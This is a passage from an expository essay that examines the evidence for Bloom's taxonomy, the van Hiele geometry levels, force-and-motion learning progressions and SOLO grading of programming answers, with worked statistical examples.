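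Scores on reading tests also fit the taxonomy only partly. *An investigation of the construct validity of a taxonomy of reading comprehension* reports on 415 students, from high school to graduate school, who answered 74 questions at the first four levels. Average difficulty rose steadily with level. But some questions from different levels were more closely correlated than questions from the same level, and a factor analysis produced 29 factors, none of which matched a level. The paper concludes that the levels seem to differ in quantity rather than quality, which would make them degrees of understanding rather than kinds.

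### The 2001 revision

Lorin Anderson published a revised taxonomy in 2001 with colleagues including David Krathwohl, who had also worked on the original. They renamed the levels as verbs and swapped the top two, so the order became remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create.

The revised taxonomy also separates what a student knows from what she does with it. It has four kinds of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge of one's own thinking and of thinking in general). Combining these with the six verbs gives 24 cells. For example, listing the steps of kneading is remembering procedural knowledge, kneading a dough is applying it, and explaining why kneading matters is understanding conceptual knowledge.

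The revisers kept the order from simple to complex, but they let neighbouring categories overlap and no longer assumed that a student must always master a simpler category before a more complex one. This looser order fits the evidence of direct links better than the strict one did. However, it's hard to say what evidence would count against it, since a student who can analyse something without understanding it would no longer do so.

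### Whether the facts have to come first

Teachers often take the taxonomy to mean that students should master the facts before they attempt harder questions. Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, tested this idea with quizzes. In one experiment, 48 college students read eight passages of about 1,000 words, each giving both sides of a debate such as whether welfare does more harm than good. They read some passages once, reread others, and took a quiz on the rest. Each quiz had either factual or higher-order questions, and students saw the correct answer after each question.

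A factual question might ask for one author's main reason for opposing welfare programmes, while a higher-order question might ask what kind of society that author would expect without them. Two days later, the students took either a factual or a higher-order test on each passage.

| After reading the passage | Score on factual test | Score on higher-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 54% | 44% |
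| Read it again | 54% | 49% |
| Factual quiz | 78% | 46% |
| Higher-order quiz | 53% | 72% |

The factual quiz taught the students facts but barely changed their higher-order scores. Agarwal also ran an experiment with sixth-graders, using their own textbook and quizzes in class. Quizzes that mixed factual and higher-order questions improved their higher-order scores, while factual quizzes alone did not.

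Nebel, in *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy*, points out that the final questions were very similar to the quiz questions. Agarwal had only reworded them. By the taxonomy's rule, a student who saw the answer two days earlier may need only to remember it, so the 72 per cent could partly measure knowledge. The hardest questions also required less than their labels suggest. In one meant for the "create" category, students chose among four predictions of how an author would react to losing a job.

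Neither objection explains why the factual quiz failed to help, which is the result that matters for teachers. It undermines the advice to delay harder questions, since learning more facts didn't by itself make students better at answering them. It doesn't refute the strict cumulative claim, because every student had read the passages and so knew some of the facts.

### Whether raters agree on a question's level

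In all of this research, somebody had to decide the level of each question. If two people classify the same question differently, a finding about "analysis questions" may depend on who did the classifying. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of cases in which raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion in which they would agree if they assigned levels at random but used each level as often as they actually do. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

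Larsen and colleagues used the revised taxonomy to classify 940 biology questions. Most came from 12 courses at one American university, and the rest were sample questions from two standardised exams. Three raters independently classified 159 of the questions, and their agreement, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.70 for the verbs and 0.68 for the kinds of knowledge. Since 44 per cent of all the questions called for remembering and 37 per cent for understanding, raters who guessed in those proportions would agree about a third of the time. A kappa of 0.70 therefore means that two raters agreed on roughly four questions in five.

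This agreement is respectable, but the raters had trained together and discussed each batch of questions, so teachers working alone would probably agree less. The raters also had trouble telling "understand" from "analyse", because the first includes comparing and explaining while the second includes differentiating and organising. They settled on a rule, borrowed from a scheme for grading students' answers, that a question about a single relationship calls for understanding and one about several connected relationships calls for analysis, though other raters could reasonably choose another rule. They also judged each question by its text alone, without knowing what had happened in class, so some questions they put under "analyse" may have tested only memory.

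The two dimensions of the revised taxonomy were correlated. If they had been independent, about 17 per cent of the questions would have asked students to remember factual knowledge, but 28 per cent did. Questions about procedural knowledge mostly asked students to apply it. Larsen and colleagues can't say whether the pattern comes from biology or from teachers' habits in writing questions. Neither dimension is redundant, though, since questions about conceptual knowledge ranged from remembering to creating, and Larsen and colleagues recommend using both.

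They also checked whether a question's wording indicates its level. Many teachers' guides list verbs for each level, and some researchers have tried to classify questions automatically by their verbs. But 57 per cent of the questions used a question word such as "which" or "what" instead of a verb such as "describe". The five most common prompts, "which", "what", "how", "describe" and "explain", each appeared at at least five of the six levels.

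Larsen and colleagues measured how widely each word was spread across the levels with an index that ecologists use for the mix of species in a habitat. The index is 0 if all of a word's uses fall at one level and 1 if they are spread evenly over the levels where it appears. The five most common prompts scored between 0.58 and 0.85. The verb lists may still be of some use for words at the lower end of that range, because a word that appears at five levels can score 0.58 and still have about 73 per cent of its uses at a single level. A teacher could use such a word to guess a question's level, but should read the question before relying on the guess.

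### Working out which levels a person has

Average scores and correlations describe groups, whereas the cumulative claim is about individuals. A *cognitive diagnostic model* is a statistical method for estimating which skills each person has from the pattern of her right and wrong answers. It begins with a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each question requires. The model assumes that everyone either has or lacks each skill, so three skills allow $2^3 = 8$ possible profiles. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer is

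$$P(\text{correct})=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if the person has every skill the question requires}\\ g & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess.

If a multiple-choice question has $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.25$, people with the skill answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and others 25 per cent, so a correct answer is 3.6 times as likely from someone who has the skill. For a person who started with an even chance of having the skill, three correct answers to such questions raise the probability to 98 per cent. Two correct answers and one wrong one raise it to 63 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the values of $s$ and $g$, and the share of people with each profile, that best match everyone's answers.

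Ravand, Shahi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring cognitive levels in high-stakes testing*, applied a more general model of this type to 1,000 applicants for PhD programmes in English in Iran. The applicants had answered 30 multiple-choice questions on grammar, vocabulary and reading. Six experts assigned each question to a level of the revised taxonomy and agreed that none called for applying, evaluating or creating. The final Q-matrix had eight questions for "remember", 15 for "understand" and seven for "analyse". Each question required only one level, so the model didn't assume that the levels were cumulative. These are the estimated profiles:

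| Remember | Understand | Analyse | Share of applicants | Possible in a cumulative order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 38.4% | yes |
| yes | no | no | 12.2% | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 7.2% | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 22.4% | yes |
| no | yes | yes | 13.7% | no |
| no | yes | no | 3.4% | no |
| no | no | yes | 2.0% | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.7% | no |

Ravand and colleagues argue that the rarity of some profiles, such as "understand" alone, supports a hierarchy. But about 20 per cent of applicants have a profile that a strict order rules out. Most of these applicants have the upper two levels without "remember". Fewer applicants, about 10 per cent, would have that profile if the three levels were unrelated.

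The data fit one step of the order much better than the other. Only 7 per cent of the applicants who could analyse were unable to understand, which is consistent with a cumulative order and some measurement error. But 37 per cent of those who could understand lacked the "remember" skill. Hill and McGaw had also found that knowledge was the level that didn't fit. This may be because memory questions test whether someone knows particular items. An applicant might read English very well and still not know the few words or rules that the test happened to include.

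The results are less reliable than their reported precision implies. Ravand and colleagues report that 56 per cent of applicants had mastered "remember", 39 per cent "understand" and 28 per cent "analyse", which is the order the taxonomy predicts. But adding up the profiles gives 43, 47 and 39 per cent, which puts "understand" first.

The experts' classifications are a bigger problem. Ravand and colleagues didn't calculate agreement between the six experts, but they mention that combining all their choices would have linked nearly every question to all three levels, which suggests that the experts disagreed a great deal. The researchers instead refined each expert's Q-matrix and kept the one that scored best on a measure of fit that penalises complicated models. A different expert's matrix scored best on another common measure.

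Pattisapu Fox and Golden (2020), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Modeling to Investigate Learning Taxonomy Assumptions*, used the same approach in a smaller study to test whether several skills rest on a common base. They analysed two social psychology exams, taken by 86 and 47 students, and sorted the questions into three skills that the revised taxonomy places under "understand": explaining, classifying or comparing, and inferring or interpreting. In one model, each question required only its own skill. In the other, every question also required a shared skill, such as remembering, and this model did worse on both exams. But they sorted the questions by key words, which the biology questions suggest is unreliable. The model would also barely be able to detect a shared skill that nearly every student had, because it can only detect skills that some students lack.

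### Sorting aims or describing minds

A defender of the taxonomy can reply that it sorts the aims of teaching and was never meant to describe minds. Bloom and colleagues give good support for this when they compare their task to classifying books in a library, where the labels "fiction" and "nonfiction" don't rank one kind of book above the other. They also write that they are classifying the intended behaviour of students, and they accept that what students actually learn may differ from it. On this view, the correlations between levels don't matter.

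In the same chapter, Bloom and colleagues distinguish a classification, which only has to be useful and easy to communicate, from a taxonomy, whose order has to match some "real" order in the things it covers. They chose to build a taxonomy and offered their examination results as evidence for its order. The defence therefore works for the six classes but not for the claim that each builds on the last.

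Several common uses need only the classes. A biology department can check whether its exams test anything beyond memory, and the 940 questions suggest that many test little else. Colleges can exchange questions, as the examiners in Boston wanted to. In *A way of using taxonomies to demonstrate that applied qualifications and curricula*, Suto, Greatorex and colleagues call educational taxonomies "essentially schemes of classification" and use them to show that vocational qualifications cover several areas of knowledge. Even these uses require raters to put the same question in the same class. Agreement on four questions in five is probably enough to describe a whole exam, because some of the mistakes cancel out, but it is a weak basis for judging a single question.

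Other uses depend on the order of the levels. One is making students master the facts before they get harder questions, and Agarwal's results give a reason not to do this. Another is telling students which levels they have reached, which at least one institution was already doing in the 1950s. A report that a student has reached analysis but not synthesis is a claim about the student, so it needs more support than the examiners' sorting of the questions.

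## Placing learners on levels: school geometry and the physics of motion

Bloom and colleagues set out to sort questions, and teachers then applied the scheme to students. In the 1950s, the Dutch educators Dina van Hiele-Geldof and Pierre van Hiele developed a theory that was about students from the start. It describes five ways of thinking about shapes and tries to explain why so many students struggle with school geometry. Suppose a teacher draws a square and asks whether it is a rectangle.

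| Level | Usual name | How a pupil at this level would answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognition | No. Rectangles look like doors, and this doesn't. |
| 2 | Analysis | No. A rectangle has four right angles, two long sides and two short ones, and all the sides of a square are equal. |
| 3 | Informal deduction | Yes. A rectangle is any four-sided figure with four right angles, so squares are included. |
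| 4 | Formal deduction | Yes, and the pupil can also prove from the axioms that a parallelogram with one right angle must have four, so that "parallelogram with a right angle" defines the same figures. |
| 5 | Rigour | That depends on the axioms. In a geometry where the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, no four-sided figure has four right angles. |

Burger and Shaughnessy (1986), in *Characterizing the van Hiele Levels of Development in Geometry*, met pupils much like those at Levels 1 to 3. To a fifth-grader they call Bud, a square standing on one corner was not a square, but it became one after a turn of 45 degrees. Amy, an eighth-grader, said that rectangles have two longer sides, which leaves squares out. Don, in tenth grade, defined a rectangle as a parallelogram with at least one right angle. (Burger and Shaughnessy count from 0, so their Level 1 is Level 2 in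 the table.)

According to the theory, pupils go through the levels in a fixed order and cannot skip any. The Ohio Department of Education's *Van Hiele Model of Geometric Thinking* adds that progress depends on teaching rather than age, so pupils in one classroom may be at different levels.

Each level also has its own language, and *Geometrical Sense Making* reports Pierre van Hiele's view that what is correct at one level can be incorrect at another. "Squares aren't rectangles" is correct in Amy's language, where "rectangle" means a figure with two long sides and two short ones, but false in Don's. A teacher may think a short definition on the board is complete, while a pupil at Level 2 worries about all the properties it leaves out.

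This is a good reason to think the theory's levels differ in kind. Amy could keep adding true facts about rectangles to her list without ever counting squares as rectangles. To reach Level 3, she has to use the list differently, by picking out a few properties from which the others follow.

### Thirty-two patterns

If the levels come in a fixed order, a pupil who passes one level should also pass every level below it. The correlations that researchers used on Bloom's taxonomy test this prediction about individual pupils only indirectly. If a test gives each pupil a pass or a fail at each of five levels, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of results. Only six fit a strict order: no passes, Level 1 alone, Levels 1 and 2, and so on up to all five. In the other 26, the pupil passes some level but fails a lower one.

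Zalman Usiskin of the University of Chicago led the first large study of this prediction. His team tested about 2,500 students in five states at the beginning and end of a one-year geometry course, according to the University of Chicago School Mathematics Project's *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Secondary School Geometry*. The test had 25 multiple-choice questions, five for each level, and each question had five options. The team based the questions on what the van Hieles had written about pupils' behaviour at each level, and tried them out in interviews before using them.

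In his 1982 report, Usiskin could assign a level to between 68 and 92 per cent of the students, depending on how he marked the test. But many students would fit the order even if no level depended on another. Suppose that 90 per cent of students pass Level 1, 70 per cent Level 2, 40 per cent Level 3, 20 per cent Level 4 and 10 per cent Level 5, and that passing each level is independent of passing the others. Then 63 per cent of students would still have one of the six patterns that fit the order, because most people pass easy tests and fail hard ones. With pass rates like these, a fit of 68 per cent would be weak evidence for the order and a fit of 92 per cent would be strong evidence.

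Usiskin concluded that Level 5 either does not exist or cannot be tested, and he also scored the test without it. Gutiérrez and Jaime, in *Estudio de las características de los niveles de van Hiele*, gave trainee teachers tests on polygons, measurement and solids. They too found that Levels 1 to 4 form a hierarchy and that Level 5 differs from them.

### Three right or four

Usiskin marked the test in two ways, counting a level as passed with three right answers out of five or with four. A pupil who guesses at random among five options gets at least three right with a probability of

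$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 per cent. For at least four right, only the last two terms count, and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. A student who has reached Level 2 and guesses at everything above it has three opportunities to pass by luck. With a mark of three, about 16 per cent of such students would pass at least one level they hadn't reached, and with a mark of four only 2 per cent would.

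The stricter mark fails more students who deserve to pass. A student who has reached a level and has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of its five questions correctly will get at least three right 94 per cent of the time, but at least four right only 74 per cent of the time. Changing the mark can move a student down a level, or change whether the student's results match one of the six patterns that fit the order, as these invented scores show.

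| Right answers at Levels 1 to 5 | Result with a mark of three | Result with a mark of four |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | doesn't fit (passes 4, fails 3) | Level 2 |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 1 | Level 3 | doesn't fit (passes 3, fails 2) |

Similarly, in Usiskin's data, the level that separated students likely to succeed at writing proofs from those likely to fail depended on the pass mark. It was Level 3 with a pass mark of three and Level 2 with a pass mark of four. The students and their proofs were the same, so a statement such as "pupils need Level 3 for proof" means little without a pass mark.

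Students' van Hiele levels predicted their success with proofs fairly well, but an ordinary multiple-choice geometry test taken at about the same time predicted it better. The van Hiele test may therefore measure how much geometry a student knows rather than their level of understanding. The levels might still be real, but the test's ability to predict success with proofs is not much evidence for them.

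### A dispute about reliability

The Chicago team also calculated how consistently the five questions at each level ranked the students, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the start of the school year the figures for Levels 1 to 5 were 0.31, 0.44, 0.49, 0.13 and 0.10, which are low, and by spring they had risen only slightly. The team thought the cause might be that each level had so few questions. A standard formula can check this explanation, because it predicts the reliability $r_k$ of a test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

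$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With 25 questions at each level instead of five, the figures for Levels 1 to 3 would rise to 0.69, 0.80 and 0.83, which are respectable, but those for Levels 4 and 5 would reach only 0.43 and 0.36. Perhaps so few students had reached Levels 4 and 5 in the autumn that nearly everyone was guessing, so there was little real difference for the questions to detect.

In *Criterion-Referenced Reliability Indices Associated with the van Hiele Geometry Test*, Crowley (1990) argued that these reliability figures are meant for tests that rank students against one another, whereas the van Hiele test has to decide whether each student has reached a level. If everyone in a class had mastered Level 1 and made only occasional slips, the usual coefficient would be close to zero, even though the test had placed everyone correctly.

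A better measure of reliability is how often two equivalent tests would give a student the same result. For the student who is right 80 per cent of the time, the results would agree 89 per cent of the time with a pass mark of three and 61 per cent with a pass mark of four. So the higher pass mark protects better against lucky guesses but can be less reliable.

Mark Wilson, a specialist in educational measurement, also published a reanalysis of the test in 1990, and other researchers have since cited his article and Crowley's as reasons to distrust multiple-choice tests of the levels. Usiskin and his colleague Sharon Senk replied to both the same year. The dispute matters less for comparing whole classes than for choosing individuals, which researchers now often use the test to do. Astuti and two colleagues, for instance, used it to pick six of 38 pupils for closer study.

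Later work on the test has mostly supported the order of the lower four levels but has found fault with particular questions. *Examining Psychometric Properties and Level Classification of the van Hiele Geometry Test* (Chen, Senk and colleagues, 2019) used diagnostic models like those Ravand and colleagues applied to the PhD applicants in Iran, and its results supported a hierarchy. A 2023 follow-up found the sequence in the first four levels but suggested that questions 16 and 19, both at Level 4, may not measure what they are supposed to.

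For *Identification of Problematic Items and Analysis of Distractors* (2026), Bočková, Pavlovičová and Rybanský gave the first 20 questions to 781 Slovak ninth-graders. On average, the pupils answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly at Level 1, 53 at Level 2, 43 at Level 3 and 25 at Level 4. Guessing alone would give 20 per cent. Like the results of Bloom and colleagues' examinations, the decline shows only that the levels differ in difficulty, although Bočková and colleagues say it confirms the hierarchy.

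Their analysis of individual questions is more informative. Question 14 concerns which kinds of shape belong to which others, the same idea that separates Amy from Don. Only 21 per cent of pupils got it right, and even the strongest were more likely to choose one of the wrong options, although 64 per cent could pick out rectangles on question 13, which also belongs to Level 3. Pupils who did better on the rest of the test did worse on question 19. It covers definitions and proof, which Slovak pupils of that age have not studied. Stols (2015) had already found that pupils guessed at question 19, and that question 14 doesn't specify the definitions of the shapes. A pupil whose textbook defined rectangles as having unequal sides could reason correctly from that definition and lose the mark.

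The Slovak results also show how much scores depend on the curriculum. The hardest Level 1 question asked pupils to find the parallelograms, a term that Slovak schools introduce only in the eighth grade. If schools everywhere teach the names of shapes before their properties, and properties before proofs, pupils will seem to climb the levels in order whether or not their thinking requires it. This doesn't refute the van Hieles, who expected progress to depend on teaching, but testing pupils who have had similar lessons can't show that another order is impossible. The test remains popular, and in 2026 Protacio used it with 167 college students in the Philippines.

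### Listening to pupils reason

A multiple-choice test can't show why a pupil chose an option, so some researchers interviewed pupils instead. In 1983 Joanne Mayberry published a study of future primary school teachers. She asked them questions at four levels on seven topics, including squares, circles and congruence. The answers supported the order of the levels, but a student could be at one level for squares and another for circles, and such a student has no overall level. According to Stols, many students in her study and in a similar Australian one failed to recognise a square as a rectangle.

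Matching questions to levels is still a problem in interviews. Lawrie (1993) found that students did very differently on some questions that Mayberry had written for the same level, and thought that earlier teaching or rote learning might explain this. In geometry, as with circuits, a pupil can use a memorised rule to answer a question meant to require reasoning. Lowry's fourth-graders, for example, tried to find areas and perimeters with formulas they had learned by heart.

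Burger and Shaughnessy interviewed 45 people, from kindergarten pupils to university mathematics students, for 40 to 90 minutes each. Three researchers then independently assigned levels to 14 of them from the tapes. One task was a guessing game in which the interviewer revealed clues about a shape one by one, and the pupil had to stop her as soon as the clues settled what it was. For a parallelogram, the first seven clues amounted to this:

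1. The figure is closed and has four straight sides.
2. Two of its sides are long and two are short.
3. The long sides match in length.
4. So do the short sides.
5. The angles are not all equal.
6. Two angles are equal to each other.
7. So are the remaining two.

Two more clues were that the opposite sides were parallel, but a pupil who reasons carefully doesn't need them. After the fourth clue, the shape could still be a parallelogram, including a rectangle, or a kite, in which the two long sides meet. The fifth clue rules out the rectangle. The seventh rules out the kite, because a kite with two such pairs of equal angles would need four equal sides or four equal angles. Pupils at Level 1 treated the game as pure guesswork, those at Level 2 used the clues to confirm a guess, and Don, at Level 3, eliminated types of shape one by one. Only a mathematics undergraduate built a formal argument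 from the clues.

The researchers generally agreed on pupils' levels, and the results fitted the claim that the levels form a hierarchy. But Burger and Shaughnessy concluded that the levels are more continuous than the theory suggests. When the researchers disagreed, one might put a pupil at Level 2 with signs of Level 1, while another put the same pupil at Level 1 with signs of Level 2. Some pupils moved back and forth between levels on a single task as the interviewer questioned them. Karen, who had finished a geometry course, showed brief signs of Level 3 when pressed but otherwise preferred Level 2, and she seemed to have slipped back since the course ended.

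Interviews and the Chicago test agree moderately well. In 1987 Janet Bobango interviewed two sets of 16 students using Burger and Shaughnessy's tasks and compared their interview levels with their test results. The correlation was 0.62 for the set interviewed before a month of teaching, who worked on triangles, and 0.84 for the set interviewed afterwards, who worked on quadrilaterals. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance.

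### How far a pupil has acquired each level

A single label would misdescribe a student who is between levels. In *An Alternative Paradigm to Evaluate the Acquisition of the van Hiele Levels*, Gutiérrez, Jaime and Fortuny (1991) instead gave each student four scores, showing how far the student had acquired each of the first four levels. A score below 15 means no acquisition and one above 85 means complete acquisition, with low, intermediate and high in between. They admit that the exact boundaries are somewhat subjective.

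Their test had nine open questions about solids such as cubes and pyramids. Markers first decided which level of reasoning an answer showed, then gave it points for how complete and correct it was. A correct and fully justified answer earned 100, a clear but wrong argument 75, an answer that mixed two levels 50, and a wrong answer with only traces of the level 20. Here are the paper's scores for a hypothetical student. A dash means the question can't show that level.

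| | 1a | 1b | 1c | 1d | 2 | 3a | 3b | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – | – | 100 |
| Level 2 | 100 | 80 | 75 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – | – | 76 |
| Level 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| Level 4 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

This student has complete acquisition of Level 1, high acquisition of Level 2, low acquisition of Level 3 and none of Level 4. A teacher learns more from this profile than from the label "Level 2", because it shows that the student still sometimes judges solids by how they look and has begun to connect their properties.

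Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 41 trainee teachers and nine eighth-graders. No one got beyond low acquisition of Level 4. Of the 50, 46 never scored higher on a level than on the one below it, which the researchers took as support for the hierarchy.

Much of that order comes from the scoring, however. In the table, the answer to question 4 earns 20 points at Level 4 but 100 at Level 3, because the scheme credits anyone who reasons at a level with mastery of the levels below. The same four questions determine the scores for Levels 3 and 4, so no student could score higher at Level 4 than at Level 3. Levels 1 and 2 share five questions, so a reversal between them was almost ruled out too. A reversal was a serious possibility only between Levels 2 and 3, and that is where the exceptions occurred. Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that faults in the test, the scoring method or the students' earlier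 teaching might explain them.

### Levels for force and motion

Science educators have drawn up similar schemes, called *learning progressions*, which describe in order how students' understanding of a topic develops towards the scientific account. Alicia Alonzo and Jeffrey Steedle made one for force and motion. At the first level, a student thinks of force as a push or pull that may or may not involve movement. At the second, she believes that a moving object always has a force on it in the direction of motion and that a stationary object has no force on it. At the third, she knows that the forces on a stationary object can balance, but thinks that an object's speed is proportional to the force on it. At the fourth, she knows that a net force changes an object's speed or direction.

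Their questions resemble those on the Force Concept Inventory, but each answer option corresponds to a level. One question might be why a puck keeps sliding across smooth ice at a steady speed. "The force of the hit is still pushing it" would be a Level 2 answer, "a steady force is acting on it" Level 3, and "no net force is needed" Level 4. Alonzo and Steedle found that such questions placed students more precisely than open questions did and drew out ideas closer to the ones students expressed in interviews.

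Placing a student on one level assumes that she uses the same ideas from one problem to the next. Suppose three students each answer four questions.

| Student | Levels of the four answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3 |

Only student A's thinking fits the description of Level 3. Student B may think that a struck puck carries its force along with it, yet know from her teacher's example that the forces on a car at steady speed balance. An average would put all three students on Level 3, although B and C never gave a Level 3 answer.

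In 2009 Steedle and Richard Shavelson looked for students like these with *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that searches for hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. Suppose half of all students choose the Newtonian answer to each of two questions. If their answers to the two were unrelated, 25 per cent would choose it both times, 50 per cent once and 25 per cent never. Now suppose instead that there are two equal groups, and that one chooses the Newtonian answer 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Then 41 per cent of students would choose it both times, 18 per cent once and 41 per cent never. The surplus of consistent students reveals the groups. With more questions, a computer can estimate each group's size and typical answers from the formula

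$$P(\text{a set of answers})=\sum_{c}\pi_c\prod_{j}p_{cj}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of students in group $c$, and $p_{cj}$ is the chance that a member of that group gives the answer observed on question $j$. The researcher adds groups until another one no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

The method doesn't need to assume that the groups are ordered or match any proposed levels, which makes it a fairer test of a progression than Gutiérrez and colleagues' scoring was of the van Hiele hierarchy. If the progression is right, each group should favour the answers of one level across all the problems. Steedle and Shavelson found that students whose understanding was close to the scientific account did answer consistently, but many others drew on ideas from several levels and could not be placed on any one of them. When the researchers assigned students to the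 progression's levels anyway, students with quite different beliefs about force ended up at the same level, so a lesson designed for that level would suit some of them but not others.

A defender of the progression could say that the inconsistent students are in transition, like Karen. If so, they should show mixtures of neighbouring levels, such as 2 and 3, which fade as they learn. The rival view is that beginners hold many separate pieces of knowledge and use whichever one a problem brings to mind. In that case any mixture is possible, and it should change with the wording or setting of the problem. This rival view is close to Halloun and Hestenes's defence of the Force Concept Inventory.

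Latent class analysis alone can't settle whether students fall into distinct levels, because the groups it finds depend on which questions the researcher asks, and it can divide a smooth range of ability into groups that look like steps. But Steedle and Shavelson's result weakens the case for placing every student on one level, since the levels describe beginners worst, and beginners are the students teachers most need to diagnose.

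Sikorski and Hammer (2010) make a related complaint about progressions for heredity, force and motion, and matter. Most supporters of learning progressions say that students can take different paths, but the progressions they publish usually describe a single sequence of levels.

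## Understanding a program: from following the steps to predicting the effect of a change

Tests about computer programs leave less room for argument about what a student's answer shows than tests of geometry and motion do, because the rules of a programming language are exact and anyone can run a program to see what it does. A tester can also change one line, ask a student what will happen, and run the program again to check. This should make it easier to distinguish students who can only follow a program's steps from those who can predict the effect of a change.

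In 1981 the psychologist Beth Adelson showed beginners and expert programmers 16 lines of code, one at a time and in random order, and asked them to recall as many as they could. The lines came from three short programs, but they could also be grouped by syntax, such as lines that begin a loop. Over several rounds, beginners tended to recall lines with the same syntax together, while experts grouped lines that worked together in a program. For example, given the lines "for each price on the bill", "for each guest on the list" and "add the price to the total", a beginner might recall the two "for each" lines together. An expert would be more likely to recall the line about prices with the line about the total, because those two lines add up a bill.

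Chi and colleagues found much the same difference between people who sorted physics problems by ramps and people who sorted them by energy. But recall shows only how people organise code in memory. Someone could remember that two lines belong together without being able to predict the effect of changing one of them.

### Grading explanations of a loop

Bloom's taxonomy classifies questions, and the van Hiele levels classify learners. The education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis graded answers instead, using a scheme they published in 1982 and called SOLO, short for "structure of the observed learning outcome". An answer's grade depends on how much of the problem it covers and whether it connects the parts. A short loop shows how this works:

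```
ok = True
for i in range(len(a) - 1):
    if a[i] > a[i + 1]:
        ok = False
```

Here `a` is a list of numbers, and `a[i]` is the number at position `i`. The loop compares each number except the last with the next one. These are four possible explanations of the loop.

| Explanation | SOLO level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It checks whether i is bigger than i + 1. That never happens, so ok stays True." | Prestructural | Confuses a position in the list with the number stored there |
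| "It goes through the list." | Unistructural | Correct, but covers only one part |
| "It sets ok to True, then compares each number with the next, and if the number is bigger it sets ok to False." | Multistructural | Covers every part without saying what they achieve together |
| "It checks whether the numbers are in order, smallest first." | Relational | Combines the parts into a purpose |

A fifth level, *extended abstract*, is for answers that go beyond the problem, such as pointing out that the same method could check whether names are in alphabetical order.

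The multistructural answer is almost a translation of the code into English, so a student needs little more than parsing to give it. To give the relational answer, she has to see that nothing sets `ok` back to True, so a single pair in the wrong order leaves it False.

For *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2006), Lister, Simon and colleagues put a loop like this in the final exam of a first programming course and asked 108 students to explain in plain English what it did. A third gave a relational answer, which states the loop's purpose, and half gave a multistructural one, which describes the code line by line. Seven of eight computer science teachers gave relational answers to the same question. Students who did well on nine other questions about code were more likely to state the loop's purpose. About 50% of students in the top half of the class did so, while line-by-line answers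 were the most common in the bottom half.

A student who describes code line by line may still know its purpose, because the instruction to explain what the code does could mean either. Lister and colleagues reply that nearly all the teachers gave the purpose when they had the same instruction, but teachers know what examiners usually want. *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers* (2008) provides better evidence. It studied 120 exam scripts with a less ambiguous instruction, and many students still described the code line by line. The students were also fairly consistent in the level of their answers, unlike many of the beginners in Steedle and Shavelson's study of force and motion, but three questions are too few to show much about consistency.

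A relational answer can also come from memory. A student who saw this loop in class may recognise it and recall what it is for. A tester could check by adding two lines at the end of the loop:

```
    else:
        ok = True
```

Each comparison now overwrites the result of the one before, so only the last pair matters. With the list 3, 1, 2, the loop sets `ok` to False when it compares 3 with 1, then back to True when it compares 1 with 2, so `ok` ends up True for a list that is out of order. A student who only recognises the general look of the loop will still say that it checks the order, while one who knows why the original works should see that the extra lines break it.

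### When seeing the purpose leads to a wrong answer

An international study in 2004 tested students on a loop that seems to count the numbers two sorted lists have in common. The loop works backwards from the end of each list and stops before it reaches the first position. The lists 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7 have three numbers in common, but the loop never compares the 1s, so the correct answer is 2. Of the students tested, 65 per cent answered 2 and 21 per cent answered 3.

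Lister and colleagues later asked eight teachers to think aloud as they solved the same problem. Five worked out the loop's purpose and used it to get an answer, but two of them overlooked the early stop and got it wrong. Students mostly traced the loop step by step, a multistructural approach that gives the right answer if done carefully. Adelson had found in 1984 that beginners sometimes outperformed experts on unnatural tasks. A higher SOLO level therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. Lister and colleagues also say that SOLO is not a model of how thinking develops, and they don't recommend teaching its levels in order.

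The names in a program can mislead readers too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) draws on an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted the output of short programs. Some of the programs had been changed to make them harder to read without affecting what they did. The students were right 40 per cent of the time on the original code and 31 per cent when it had both uninformative names and a scrambled order of steps. Misleading names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34 to 26 per cent, but the most experienced students' accuracy rose from 40 to 56 per cent. The rise may be due to chance, since the 56 per cent seems to come from only 27 answers. The beginners' accuracy would be expected to drop if they relied on names to guess what the code did.

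Le and colleagues use Carsten Schulte's Block Model to identify where a reader goes wrong. The model distinguishes between understanding single elements of code, blocks of lines, the relations between blocks, and the whole program.

### Five levels for Euclid's algorithm

Someone who can state a program's purpose may still be unable to predict what a change to it would do. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) proposed a scale for understanding an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. The scale is based on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding and includes predicting the effects of changes.

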